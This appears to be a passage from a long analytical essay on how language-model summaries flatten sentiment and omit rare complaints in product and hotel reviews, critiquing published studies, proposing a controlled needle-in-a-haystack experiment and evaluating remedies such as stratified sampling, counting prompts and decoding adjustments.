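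Answering that requires dividing each figure by the share of reviews that were originally positive or negative, which the paper doesn't give. If, for illustration, 80% of the reviews were positive, 8% neutral and 12% negative, then about 9% of positive reviews would have become neutral (7.4/80), compared with about 33% of negative ones (3.9/12). Including reviews that switched between positive and negative raises these rates to about 10% and 44%, so negative reviews would have lost their tone about four times as often as positive ones.

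The 80% and 12% are invented, but the direction of the result doesn't depend much on them. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, complaints changed at a higher rate as long as positive reviews outnumbered negative ones by more than about 1.4 to 1. The minimum ratio was 1.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.8 for Llama 3 8B and 2.5 for Phi-3-mini. Schoenmueller and colleagues found that most reviews on most platforms are at the positive end of the scale, so the ratio in the electronics reviews was probably higher than all of these.

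However, labelling errors could produce a similar pattern. In a separate check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mistook 3% of 800 positive reviews for negative ones, it would add 24 false complaints to about 120 real ones. If it then labelled the summaries of those 24 reviews correctly, all 24 would look like complaints that the summarizing model had turned positive. The same effect lowers precision when complaints are rare.

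One way to reduce the problem is to subtract the changes in one direction from the changes in the other. If the labels are equally unreliable for reviews and summaries, random errors should move about as many texts into each category as out of it, and cancel. What remains is the net change in the size of each category, in percentage points:

| | Reviews: positive | Reviews: neutral | Reviews: negative | Interviews: positive | Interviews: neutral | Interviews: negative |
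|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −3.6 | +8.2 | −4.6 | +1.0 | +1.6 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | −3.7 | +6.6 | −2.9 | +0.4 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −2.8 | +7.5 | −4.7 | −0.3 | +2.5 | −2.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | −19.2 | +25.7 | −6.5 | +0.8 | +5.6 | −6.4 |

With the Amazon reviews, both the positive and negative categories shrank for every model, as the flattening account predicts. But the negative category probably started much smaller and so shrank by a larger proportion. With the invented shares, GPT-3.5 Turbo's negative category would shrink by 38% and its positive category by less than 5%. For all four models, the negative category shrank by a larger proportion if positive reviews outnumbered negative ones by more than three to one. These models may therefore flatten both positive and negative sentiment, but flatten negative sentiment more.

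The net change in the interviews was much smaller. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned 11.2% of all interviews from negative to neutral and 8.6% from neutral to negative. Most of its changes therefore cancelled out, and the high rate of changed labels may partly reflect how hard the interviews are to label.

A peer reviewer raised a related objection, that each text had to receive a single label even though many mix positive and negative points. In the paper's example, a customer begins a review by calling a Samsung tablet fun and useful, complains about the storage, and ends by deciding to return it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and labelled GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary of it negative, so this counted as a change of sentiment. But the summary mentions the customisation and the apps as well as the storage, the battery and the return. A reader could reasonably find the summary more faithful to the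 review than the "neutral" label.

Where a complaint comes in a review might also affect whether it is lost. In the published version, Alessa and colleagues found that 10.12% of summaries resembled the beginning of the text noticeably more than the middle. If customers tend to start with praise and put their complaints later, a model that favours the beginning would lose more complaints than praise, even if tone had no effect. The researchers could test this by moving the complaints to the start of each review.

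UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI-written summaries of those reviews. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers deliberately chose summaries that drastically changed the tone, such as from negative to positive. The result shows that severe distortion can change a decision, but a typical summary probably has a much smaller effect.

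The Weibo study, by contrast, detected no effect of the summaries on the tone of later posts. Users had to scroll to a folded summary and click on it, so many may never have read one.

### Preference training as a possible cause

Some flattening would occur in any summary, because a short text has less room for adjectives and exclamations. A human editor condensing an angry article might also remove much of the anger. To find out whether training adds to the effect, researchers have to compare the same model before and after a particular training stage.

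*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) compares the loss of negative and positive content under preference training, in which a model learns to produce answers that people prefer. The study used two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which had first learned to summarise by imitating examples. The texts were Reddit posts and news articles chosen for their clearly positive or negative tone.

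In the most common version of preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would choose. The language model then practises writing answers that receive a high reward. Left unchecked, it might drift into strange text that happens to score well, so the training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a source text x and a summary y, the model tries to maximise the average of:

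R(x, y) − β · ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here R is the reward, π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained would write summary y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model would write it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

The variance of the summaries' sentiment scores, a measure of how widely they spread, fell 42%, from 0.210 before preference training to 0.121 after training with β at 0.10. In a small check of 50 pairs of summaries, three people also judged the summaries to be more neutral after preference training, with an average score of 2.1, compared with 3.4 before.

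The human judgements matter because lower variance alone doesn't show flattening. If half of the summaries score −0.5 and half +0.5, the variance is 0.25. It would fall to zero if every summary became neutral, but also if every summary became equally positive. The paper doesn't report separate results for positive and negative texts, so it doesn't show whether the negative ones lost more feeling.

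The explanation for the fall is much less convincing than the fall itself. Krasitskii and colleagues identify the penalty as the main cause. But the penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point, which was the more expressive model. Mathematically, the best possible model under the formula satisfies:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(R(x, y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". As β grows, R/β shrinks towards zero and the trained model becomes more like the starting one. A stronger penalty should therefore preserve more of the original sentiment.

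Suppose that the starting model is equally likely to write a vivid summary or a neutral one, and that the neutral one receives a reward 0.1 higher. The formula then gives the probability of the vivid summary for each β, shown here beside the variance that the researchers measured:

| β | Probability of the vivid summary in the example | Sentiment variance in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50% | 0.210 |
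| 0.05 | 12% | 0.184 |
| 0.10 | 27% | 0.121 |
| 0.20 | 38% | 0.073 |

The example's numbers are invented, but the direction would be the same for any reward that favours neutral wording. The formula predicts that emotional tone returns as β rises, but the study found that it disappears. The result for β = 0.20 is especially odd because that model had the strongest penalty for changing, yet its tone changed the most.

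The researchers found a similar but smaller effect with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from the pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The variance fell from 0.168 with β at 0.1 to 0.152 at 0.2 and 0.141 at 0.5. A higher β should keep the model closer to its starting point in this method too, so the fall in variance was again unexpected.

Training may have stopped long before the models reached the best solution, in which case the formula would predict their behaviour poorly. The experiment, or the paper's report of it, could also contain an error. Repeating the training several times at each value of β, and measuring how far each model moved from its starting point, would help to distinguish these explanations.

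The researchers also estimated how much each part of the training encouraged or suppressed emotional words. They concluded that the penalty caused about 82% of the suppression, but their results don't support this. The 82% is the share of the penalty's own estimated influence that was negative, and the other 18% was positive. The corresponding negative shares were 58% for the reward and 75% for the part of the training that limits the size of each update. The three negative shares add up to 215%, so they can't be shares of the total suppression.

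The paper's description of Finnish and Hungarian also fits its results poorly. It describes the suppression as especially strong in these languages, but their summaries had variances of 0.163 and 0.175 after training, higher than the 0.121 for English. The drop could still have been larger in Finnish and Hungarian if their variances started higher, but the paper gives no starting values for them.

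The reward is a more likely cause than the penalty. Krasitskii and colleagues suggest that neutral wording is a safe choice when people disagree about emotional wording. But the formula depends on the average reward, not on how much the reward varies, so disagreement alone would not make the model favor neutral wording. If half of the raters liked a vivid summary exactly as much as the other half disliked it, their ratings would cancel out and would not push the model away from it. For the reward to favor neutral wording, vivid wording must score lower on average, as it would if raters disliked an overdramatic summary more than they liked a lively one.

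None of these studies measured whether raters have that preference, but it is plausible and could affect complaints more than praise. A rater may find "guests were disgusted by the bedding" unprofessional but is unlikely to object to "guests loved the breakfast". A rater who won't be staying at the hotel also has little reason to object if the complaint is softened to "minor cleanliness issues".

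## How to test for a minority-sentiment effect directly

No published study appears to have planted complaints among favourable reviews, planted praise among unfavourable ones, and compared how often a model reports each. The idea that models are especially likely to omit minority-sentiment content is therefore an inference from separate evidence about rarity and about tone. Researchers have already used most of the parts needed for an experiment that could test it directly.

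### The closest existing studies

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave 15 models up to 2,000 short texts at a time and asked which of two labels was more common. One of the five tasks used excerpts from film reviews, labelled "positive" or "negative". The researchers ran every test twice, so that each label was in the majority once. They used only texts that two models had classified correctly when given them one at a time.

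With 1,100 texts on one side and 900 on the other, every model was at least 40 percentage points more accurate with the texts in its best order than in its worst. Models generally did best when the majority came first. The researchers also read the written reasoning behind 222 wrong answers. In 72% of these, the reasoning dealt mainly with texts from the start of the input, usually stopping within the first 200.

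However, the models only had to name the majority sentiment, not report what the minority wrote. The smallest minority was 10% of the texts, and the published accuracies combine mostly positive and mostly negative collections. One example suggests that this difference could matter. Qwen3.6-Plus labelled about 200 film excerpts, sampled some others, and guessed "positive", partly because such collections often lean that way, but most of the excerpts were negative. Chen and colleagues have released their data, so others could check whether models make this error more often than the reverse.

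Gupta, Sharma and Zhao (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Long-Context LLMs on Financial Concepts*, planted needles with a particular sentiment. For example, a model might have to find all the negative headlines about one company among up to 4,010 headlines, some of which were about the same company but had a different sentiment. GPT-4o typically found 40% of the needles, compared with 86% when it only had to match the company. But the paper doesn't separate the results for positive and negative needles, and the researchers didn't set the overall tone of the haystack. GPT-4o also did poorly on this task with short inputs, so it may have found many of the headlines but misjudged their sentiment.

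*Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) studied real summaries of 905 US hotels on Tripadvisor. On a scale from −1 to 1, average sentiment was 0.94 in the summaries and 0.71 in the reviews, and the gap was larger for hotels with lower ratings. The average hotel had 4.3 stars out of 5, so most complaints were probably both negative and rare, and the study can't separate any effect of negativity from any effect of rarity.

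The scoring tool, VADER, may also have exaggerated the gap. It adds up the scores of a text's emotional words and compresses the total t to t/√(t² + 15). A total of 4 becomes 0.72 and a total of 11 becomes 0.94, so a summary can outscore the reviews just by containing more favourable words.

### Why both sentiments have to change

In a direct test, researchers could plant an incident in 30 of 1,000 reviews. The incident would be bad in one version and good in the other, and the remaining 970 reviews would be either all favourable or all unfavourable. The researchers would then ask for a summary and record how often it mentioned the incident. These results are invented:

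| | Favourable haystack | Unfavourable haystack |
|---|---|---|
| Negative needle | 40% | 85% |
| Positive needle | 88% | 55% |

Researchers who tested only the favourable haystack would find that summaries mention positive needles 48 points more often than negative ones (88 − 40). They couldn't tell whether summaries left out more of the negative needles because they were negative or because they didn't match the other reviews.

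In the unfavourable haystack, negative needles match the other reviews, and summaries mention them 30 points more often than positive ones (85 − 55). Neither negativity nor mismatch can be the only cause, because negativity alone would have made positive needles do better here too, and mismatch alone would have made the two gaps the same size.

The mismatch effect is the average of the two gaps, 39 points, which is also the difference between the average mention rates for matching needles (86.5%) and mismatched ones (47.5%). The negativity effect is half the difference between the gaps, 9 points, which is also the difference between the averages for positive needles (71.5%) and negative ones (62.5%). In this example, most of the drop in mentions comes from being in the minority.

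Negative needles also lose more than positive ones when they are in the minority, dropping 45 points (85 − 40) compared with 33 (88 − 55). This extra 12-point loss is the strictest version of a minority-sentiment effect, because rarity and negativity together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

The 12-point extra loss may also arise because needles of either kind are harder to pick up among favourable reviews. Averaged over both kinds, summaries mention 64% of needles in the favourable haystack and 70% in the unfavourable one. The extra loss is always twice this difference, because both come from the same sum: (85 + 55) − (40 + 88) = 12.

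Neutral needles could help distinguish these explanations. If summaries also mention neutral needles 6 points less often in the favourable haystack, the background could account for all 12 points. If they mention neutral needles equally often in both haystacks, an extra loss for negative minorities becomes more likely.

The size of the extra loss also depends on how researchers express it. Summaries omit 60% of negative minorities and 45% of positive ones, a ratio of 1.33. When needles match the haystack, the omission rates are 15% and 12%, a ratio of 1.25. These ratios are close, so by this measure negative minorities have hardly any extra loss. Researchers should therefore publish all four percentages as well as the differences.

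Results from one haystack may also not carry over to the other, as Hong and colleagues found when they varied topic instead of sentiment.

### The full design

The complete experiment would vary five features of the input:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Needle sentiment | Negative, neutral, positive |
| Haystack sentiment | Favourable, unfavourable |
| Prevalence of the planted incident | 1%, 3%, 10% of reviews |
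| Length | 100, 1,000, 4,000 reviews (about 13,000, 133,000 and 532,000 tokens) |
| Position of the planted reviews | Beginning, middle, end |

If rarity causes the mismatch effect, the effect should shrink as the planted incident's tone becomes more common in the haystack. The incident itself is equally common in every haystack, so the effect measures the rarity of its tone rather than its subject.

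Each model would do three tasks with each input, in separate conversations. In the first, it would answer a direct question, such as "What did the night porter do with a guest's passport?" The wording should be the same whether the porter lost the passport or found it. Leading models may get nearly all of these right. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answers simple needle questions very accurately wherever the needle is, even when the input is close to its context limit. Scores near 100% in every condition couldn't reveal a sentiment effect, but they would make retrieval failure a less likely explanation for omissions in the summaries.

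The second task would ask the model for a list, with a prompt such as "List every incident involving the hotel's staff, good or bad." Asking for every complaint would hint only at the negative needles. The list should also be short enough for the model to finish. Otherwise, needles that match the haystack's sentiment could be omitted more often just because they have more competition for space.

The third task would be an open summary, and its prompt must not tell the model to leave out the minority view. In *LFOSum*, Nayeem and Rafiei asked for the most frequent view in at most ten words, "as either entirely positive or entirely negative, not mixed", so a model that left out a minority view would have been following instructions. A small trial could help researchers choose a summary length at which matching needles appear often but not always.

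The hotel reviews in *OpinioRAG* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2025) come with ratings, which would help researchers sort them by tone. A popular hotel is unlikely to have 970 unfavourable reviews, so researchers would have to combine reviews from several hotels and remove the hotels' names. They should build the favourable haystack the same way, so that neither haystack is more varied than the other.

The two haystacks should also match in the number and length of their reviews. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 16 models and found that the number of texts affected accuracy more than the number of tokens did. Unfavourable reviews tend to be longer. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) compared 34,530 app reviews of under ten words with 17,550 longer ones and found that the short reviews were much more positive.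 Without matching for length, 970 complaints would probably contain more text than 970 favourable reviews.

Every version of a needle needs to be in the same position. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model recovered all the needles 25% of the time when there were four and 85% of the time when there were eight. Eight should have been harder, but the program had placed more of the needles in that set near the end, where they were easier to recover. The researchers discarded the result and used fixed positions instead.

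### How many trials

At the usual 5% significance level, researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d between two conditions need about this many trials in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the typical rate at which the needle appears. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.10, n is about 390. Detecting a 10-point extra loss when the minority sentiment is negative takes about 780 trials per condition, because the calculation combines the uncertainty of four percentages instead of two.

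With 780 trials per condition, the hypothetical extra loss of 12 points would have a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 18. The neutral needles would need more trials, because detecting a 6-point difference between the two haystacks takes about 1,090 trials in each if the rates are near 50%.

The full design has 162 combinations per task (3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3). At 780 trials per combination, the three tasks would require about 379,000 answers from a single model, nearly twice the 194,480 that Hong and colleagues collected from 18 models. A sensible first study would use 1,000 reviews, a prevalence of 3% and random positions, which leaves six combinations of needle and haystack, or 14,040 answers per model across the three tasks. Researchers already run tests with this many trials per condition. *Memory as a cache* (2026) used 1,024 in its main needle tests and 384 in a replication, although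 its needles were only nine tokens long.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. But some needles are easier to recover than others, so 780 trials with one needle would mostly measure how easy that needle is to recover. If researchers use each of 20 needles 39 times, and results for the same needle have a correlation of 0.1, the 780 trials provide about as much information as 160 independent ones (780 / (1 + 38 × 0.1)). With 390 needles used twice each, they provide about as much as 710.

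Researchers could recover some precision by pairing the negative and positive versions of each needle. They would insert each version at the same place in its own copy of the same haystack, then have the model summarize both copies. McNemar's test compares the number of pairs in which only the negative version appears in its summary with the number in which only the positive version does.

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) used this test in a study of AI agents that make decisions about research papers after reading reviews. It computed confidence intervals by resampling whole cases, each with all its results, to avoid treating related answers as independent.

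### Making the needles comparable

Bedbugs and a good breakfast would make a poor pair of needles, because they differ in much more than tone. A better set changes as few words as possible:

| Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| The night porter lost my daughter's passport. | The night porter photocopied my daughter's passport. | The night porter found my daughter's passport. |
| The front desk added $200 to our bill without asking. | The front desk emailed us our $200 bill without asking. | The front desk took $200 off our bill without asking. |
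| The manager moved us to a smaller room on arrival. | The manager moved us to a similar room on arrival. | The manager moved us to a larger room on arrival. |

The sentences in each row have the same number of words and share most of their vocabulary. Researchers should still compare each version's wording with both haystacks, because "larger" may be more common in favourable reviews and "smaller" in unfavourable ones. They should also remove any other review that mentions the planted incident.

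A model could favor a detailed complaint over vague praise because of its detail rather than its tone. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, when two specific reviews disagreed with two generic ones, the agents tended to follow the specific ones, whichever position they took. Each version of a needle should therefore give the same details, such as the same person, object and sum of money.

Positive and negative needles may also differ in how explicit they are. *Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026) found that positive comments outnumbered negative ones on nearly every subject in reviews of research papers, even for rejected papers, and suggested that reviewers soften criticism with praise. Researchers who copy needles from real reviews may therefore compare direct praise with indirect criticism. Having a model write the needles could cause a similar problem. In *Few-Shot and Training-Free Review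 Generation via Conversational Prompting* (2025), a model with a basic prompt produced strongly positive reviews and few negative ones. People should therefore write the needles, or at least check that both versions are equally direct.

Some needles are surprising in any context. Researchers can measure this from the probabilities a model assigns to the words of each version when that version is presented alone, and keep only the sets whose versions are about equally surprising. They should not equalise surprise within the haystack. A complaint among 970 favourable reviews is surprising partly because it is in the minority, so removing that surprise could remove the effect they want to measure.

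Severity is harder to match. The two billing needles involve the same $200, but losing $200 bothers many people more than saving it pleases them. Before the experiment, researchers could ask people how much each incident would affect their decision to book, then use only pairs with similar ratings.

Emotional wording needs a separate control because a guest's tone may not match the seriousness of the problem. Each needle could have a plain version and a version with one extra sentence, such as "We were furious" or "We were delighted". *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) used this method with 1,664 questions, adding one emotional sentence in eight different ways without changing the question.

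A safety system might also block an input because it contains a complaint about assault or a racial insult, and a simple score would count the refusal as an omission. Researchers can avoid such subjects in the main experiment, give the model each needle alone to see whether it refuses, and report refusals separately. Hong and colleagues counted only 69 refusals in 194,480 calls, but their needles were about writing advice and search software.

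Finally, the model that grades the summaries may have a sentiment bias. If half the summaries in each condition mention the incident, but the grader detects 98% of the positive mentions and 90% of the negative ones, the measured rates will be 49% and 45%. The grader alone would produce a negativity effect of 4 points, nearly half the 9 points in the invented results.

To check for this, people could grade a sample of summaries, with equal numbers from each condition, without knowing which version of the needle was in the input. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) tested sentiment classifiers on a similarly balanced set of 250 positive and 250 negative product reviews in each of two languages.

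The grader's question should also be neutral, such as "According to the summary, did the porter lose, photocopy or find the passport, or is this not mentioned?" Softened versions such as "a problem with documents" need their own category, because counting them as full mentions would hide the distortion, and counting them as omissions would overstate how much was omitted.

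## What reduces omission and distortion

Researchers have tested remedies for omission, distortion and fabrication, usually on small models and short inputs. Several remedies become less reliable as a complaint becomes rarer.

### Searching, splitting and quoting

A search program can select passages before the model reads anything, so the model has less text to process. In *Summary of a Haystack*, this improved coverage for GPT-4o but not for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A search needs a query, and a traveller who asks for a summary doesn't supply one. A review site could run a fixed list of searches for every hotel, such as "bedbugs", "food poisoning" and "theft", but it would find only the problems on that list.

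Another option is to split the input and summarise each part. Alessa and colleagues tried this on single product reviews and interviews of up to 4,000 tokens. They cut each text into thirds, summarised each third to the same length, and combined the summaries. For Llama 3 8B on the Amazon reviews, the average similarity between summary and source rose from 0.843 to 0.910, where 1 is the closest possible match.

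That comparison is doubtful because all 15 methods tested on this model's summaries, including a short instruction to be unbiased, raised the similarity and made the summaries favour the beginning of the review more often. The original summaries probably differed in some other way, such as length. Splitting still looks useful compared with the short instruction, which reached a similarity of only 0.889 and favoured the beginning in 22.9% of summaries, against 15.1% for splitting. However, splitting changed the sentiment more often than ordinary summarising did in five of the six combinations of model and dataset.

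Splitting can also lose evidence that is spread out. Suppose ten of the 1,000 hotel guests report a broken fire alarm, and a random split into ten batches puts one of those reports in each batch. If every batch summary leaves out problems that only one guest mentions, the final summary can't include the alarm.

Batching can also separate reviews that need to be read together. One guest may write that the garden suite is room 214, and another that the garden suite has mould. Two such reviews have only a 10% chance of being in the same batch, and three have a 1% chance of all being in the same batch. This may be why Xia's models did better with the full input than with selected parts on questions that required several passages.

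Passing on a list of every complaint, with its review number, is safer than passing on a short summary of each batch. The list is similar to the running list that helped GPT-4o with the résumés.

Quoting the evidence before answering works in a similar way, because it puts the relevant text close to the answer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* reports that quoting first improved GPT-4o's results on RULER by up to 4%. A program can also check that each quotation appears in the input, which exposes invented ones. This check can't detect missing quotations, so an answer that quotes 20 satisfied guests would pass even if it left out every dissatisfied one.

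### Sampling before summarising

If reviews from satisfied guests crowd out the others, one remedy is to control which reviews the model reads. In *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026) used small classifiers to label each text by sentiment, emotion and topic. They then used stratified sampling to choose texts with roughly the same mix of labels as the full collection, and had GPT-5 summarise them. The texts were Amazon reviews, Tripadvisor reviews of New York hotels, and political posts.

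With samples of 20 texts, the three sampling methods scored between 0.65 and 0.68 for topic coverage (F1), compared with 0.57 for random samples. Their summaries were also more similar to a summary of the full collection, at 0.85 to 0.87 compared with 0.77. The samples contained about 97.5% fewer tokens than the full collections. Using sentiment labels alone gave a topic score of 0.56, no better than random sampling, so sorting reviews into positive and negative isn't enough to improve topic coverage.

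The summary of the full collection is a weak standard for judging how well rare complaints are covered. If it leaves out a complaint about bedbugs, a summary of a sample that also leaves out the complaint will match it better than one that includes it.

Two of the three methods also use quotas that can exclude rare complaints completely. Each class gets its share of the 20 places, rounded to the nearest whole number:

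| Reviews in the class, out of 1,000 | Places in a sample of 20 | Chance that a random sample includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 88% |
| 30 | 1 | 46% |
| 20 | 0 | 33% |
| 10 | 0 | 18% |

The quota clearly improves on chance at 3% but is worse than chance at 2%, because no review of that class can then enter the sample.

Even the 30 bedbug reports could miss their one place, because a review has to fit the quotas for sentiment, emotion and topic at the same time. If half of the 30 guests sound angry and half disgusted, and no other guest expresses either emotion, each emotion makes up 1.5% of the reviews and gets no places, so the sampler would reject all 30 reports. Guaranteeing every class at least one place would fix this, but many small classes would require a larger sample. The third method, which scored best, has no quotas and is slower.

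### Counting opinions in the prompt

In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) changed the prompt but not the input. Their prompt tells the model to work out how many reviews are positive and how many are negative, then write a summary that reflects those numbers. The idea comes from psychology research showing that people reason better about "3 out of 100" than about an abstract probability.

They tested it on 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. One of their measures compares the balance of positive and negative statements in the summary with the balance in the reviews, and zero is a perfect match. The first figure in each cell below is for a prompt that asks for step-by-step thinking, and the second is for the same prompt with counting added:

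| | 75% positive reviews | Half and half | 75% negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.47 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.13 → 0.12 | 0.29 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.46 |

Counting helped GPT-4o a little in all three cases and made the 8B model worse in all three. In one example the researchers examined, the 8B model wrote the summary without counting, while the 70B model correctly reported four positive and four negative reviews.

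The errors were much larger for mostly negative review sets than for mostly positive ones. One would expect this if the summaries leaned positive whatever the reviews contained, and counting did little to correct it. Another of the paper's measures doesn't show this difference, so the classifier that labelled the statements may be partly responsible for it.

Each set had only eight reviews, which are easy to count, and the smallest minority was two of the eight. Models start to miscount long before 1,000 reviews. When Huang and colleagues supplied the true numbers, the summaries were the most balanced of all, which suggests having a program do the arithmetic and giving the model the totals.

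### Merging opinions before writing

Aghaebe and colleagues went further and decided what the summary should convey before a model wrote it. They used a large model to record whether the critic in each film review liked the plot, the performances, the pacing and four other aspects. A program then chose the set of verdicts that disagreed least with the critics as a whole, and a language model turned those verdicts into prose.

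They compared this with asking a model to combine all the reviews itself. The test covered 914 films, with an average of 94 reviews each. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of ten, including on how clearly they conveyed disagreement:

| | Model combines the reviews | Program merges the opinions first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
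| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The small Llama models gained the most, partly because they had sometimes written computer code instead of a summary. GPT-5 did worse with merging.

The method would be a poor choice for the hotel. Suppose 300 guests praise the cleanliness and 30 report bedbugs. The verdict "clean" disagrees with 30 guests and "dirty" disagrees with 300, so the program chooses "clean" and leaves out the bedbugs. With this way of measuring disagreement, merging gives the same verdict as majority voting on every aspect unless there is a tie, although the paper presents it as an alternative.

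The high scores for disagreement may therefore reflect a contrast between praise for one aspect and criticism of another. A summary that praises the acting and criticises the plot sounds balanced, even if it doesn't mention that critics disagreed about the acting. The program would have to pass on the counts for both sides (300 and 30) instead of a single verdict to keep the mention of bedbugs.

### Training models to cover groups equally

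Small models that can't follow a counting instruction may still improve with training. Li and colleagues used preference training to lower EC, the measure of unequal coverage between groups of reviews. For each set of texts, a model first summarized the full set. It then wrote two more summaries, one after the researchers removed some texts from the group the first summary covered best, and one after they removed some from the group it covered worst. Of the three summaries, they used the one with the lowest EC as the preferred example and the one with the highest as the rejected example.

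They also gave more weight to examples that corrected a lasting tilt towards one group. The results on sets of eight Amazon reviews, in percentage points, were:

| | EC before | EC after | Coverage parity before | Coverage parity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.95 | 6.87 | 1.89 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.36 | 6.32 | 2.83 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.32 | 6.18 | 2.48 | 0.44 |

Parity improved by about 80%, but EC improved by only 14% to 26%. The training mostly stopped the models from favouring the same group every time, which matters more to a company with thousands of products than to a traveller who reads one summary.

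Human judges compared 30 pairs of summaries and found this method fairer than ordinary preference training in 18 pairs and less fair in nine. According to another model's ratings, the training did not lower summary quality. Describing the mix of opinions in the prompt did lower it, with a large drop for Gemma.

The researchers built their training examples only around groups that made up more than 10% of a set, since removing texts from a smaller group could eliminate that group. They would therefore never have removed texts from a 3% minority. The trained models might still treat such a minority better, but the results don't show that they do.

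### Preserving tone

Alessa and colleagues found no method that reduced changes of sentiment in every case. On news interviews, a short instruction to keep the original sentiment and cover the whole text gave the lowest rate of changes for all three models they tested, by about 1 percentage point. But on product reviews, the same instruction raised Llama 3.2 3B's rate from 14.9% to 24.0%.

They also tried multiplying the probability of negative words by 0.3 as the model wrote. This gave Llama 3 8B its best result on product reviews, but reduced changes only from 14.5% to 13.6%, a difference of nine reviews in 1,000. The method increased changes in four of the six combinations of model and dataset.

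The method could also suppress true complaints. Suppose a model has written "The mattress was" and gives "infested" a probability of 50% and "comfortable" 20%, with the remaining 30% spread over many other neutral words. Multiplying the probability of "infested" by 0.3 reduces it to 15%, and rescaling all the probabilities to total 100% gives "infested" 23% and "comfortable" 31%. A model that always chooses the most probable word would now write that the mattress was comfortable.

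The overall rate of sentiment changes could hide such errors. If, in a set of 1,000 reviews, the method restored the tone of 30 positive reviews but softened 20 more complaints, the rate would fall by 1 percentage point and the method would look like an improvement. A fair test would report the rates for positive reviews and complaints separately.

Krasitskii and colleagues changed the training instead. They had blamed the loss of feeling on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so they weakened that penalty by 30% or 50% for emotional words. They report 18% and 22% less drift towards neutral summaries, but they don't define these figures, which don't follow from their other results. The variance of the sentiment scores was 0.121 after ordinary training, and 0.158 and 0.167 with the weaker penalties, which recovered 42% and 52% of the lost variance. Human raters also found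 the new summaries more expressive.

Singling out emotional words may be unnecessary, however. In the same study, halving the penalty for every word produced a variance of 0.184, higher than the targeted version's, and almost the same overlap with reference summaries. The researchers also didn't separate praise from complaints, so the recovered sentiment could be mostly praise.

### Keeping the model to its source

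To reduce fabrication, Zhang and colleagues raised the scores a model assigns to words that occur in the source, a method they call context-fidelity boosting. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token, so adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, relative to any token that gets no increase. One version adds the same amount every time. Another adds more when the source strongly affects the model's predictions, and a third also favours the source words that seem most relevant.

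With the second version, Llama 3 8B scored about 67 for factual consistency on very short summaries of news articles, compared with 43 to 52 for three rival methods. The results were much worse when a passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. On such questions, Llama 2 13B was right 11% to 26% of the time with boosting and 74% of the time with the best rival method.

That weakness matters for the hotel, since a model may assign a high probability to clean rooms. Boosting also can't favor one word over another when both occur in the reviews. If "spotless" and "infested" each gain 2 points, their relative odds stay the same. The method is better suited to blocking details that appear nowhere in the input, such as a rooftop bar the hotel doesn't have.

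Wrong details, such as an altered pressure limit, need a more precise remedy. Liu and colleagues, who measured such errors with DetailBench, proposed preference training targeted at the details. If two answers are identical except that one says "70" and the other says "75", a model can't learn to prefer the right one for its length or style, only for its number. A developer could do the same for reviews by pairing "30 guests reported bedbugs" with "3 guests reported bedbugs". This would train the model to be accurate about the complaints it mentions, but not to choose which complaints to mention.

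### One procedure for the bedbug reports

Several of these remedies can work together. No published study appears to have tested the following combination, and the numbers are invented.

1. **Classify.** A model reads each of the 1,000 reviews separately and chooses labels from a list of problems. Of the 30 guests with bedbugs, 22 name the insects and eight mention only bites. The model labels the 22 correctly but files the eight under "poor sleep". It also applies the bedbug label to five reviews that say there were none.
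2. **Count.** A program finds 27 reviews with the bedbug label. This is close to the true 30 only because the two kinds of error partly cancel.
3. **Sample.** The program selects 40 reviews, with at least three for every serious problem. They contain about 5,300 tokens, compared with 133,000 for the full set. The chance that all three bedbug reviews are false alarms is about 0.3%.
4. **Summarise.** The model receives the sample and the counts, and writes that about 27 reviews mention bedbugs, with the numbers of the three it read. A reader can look these up, and may discover that one of them reports no insects.
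5. **Check.** A second model answers a specific question for each serious label, such as "Does the summary mention bedbugs?" If the answer is no, the first model rewrites the summary.

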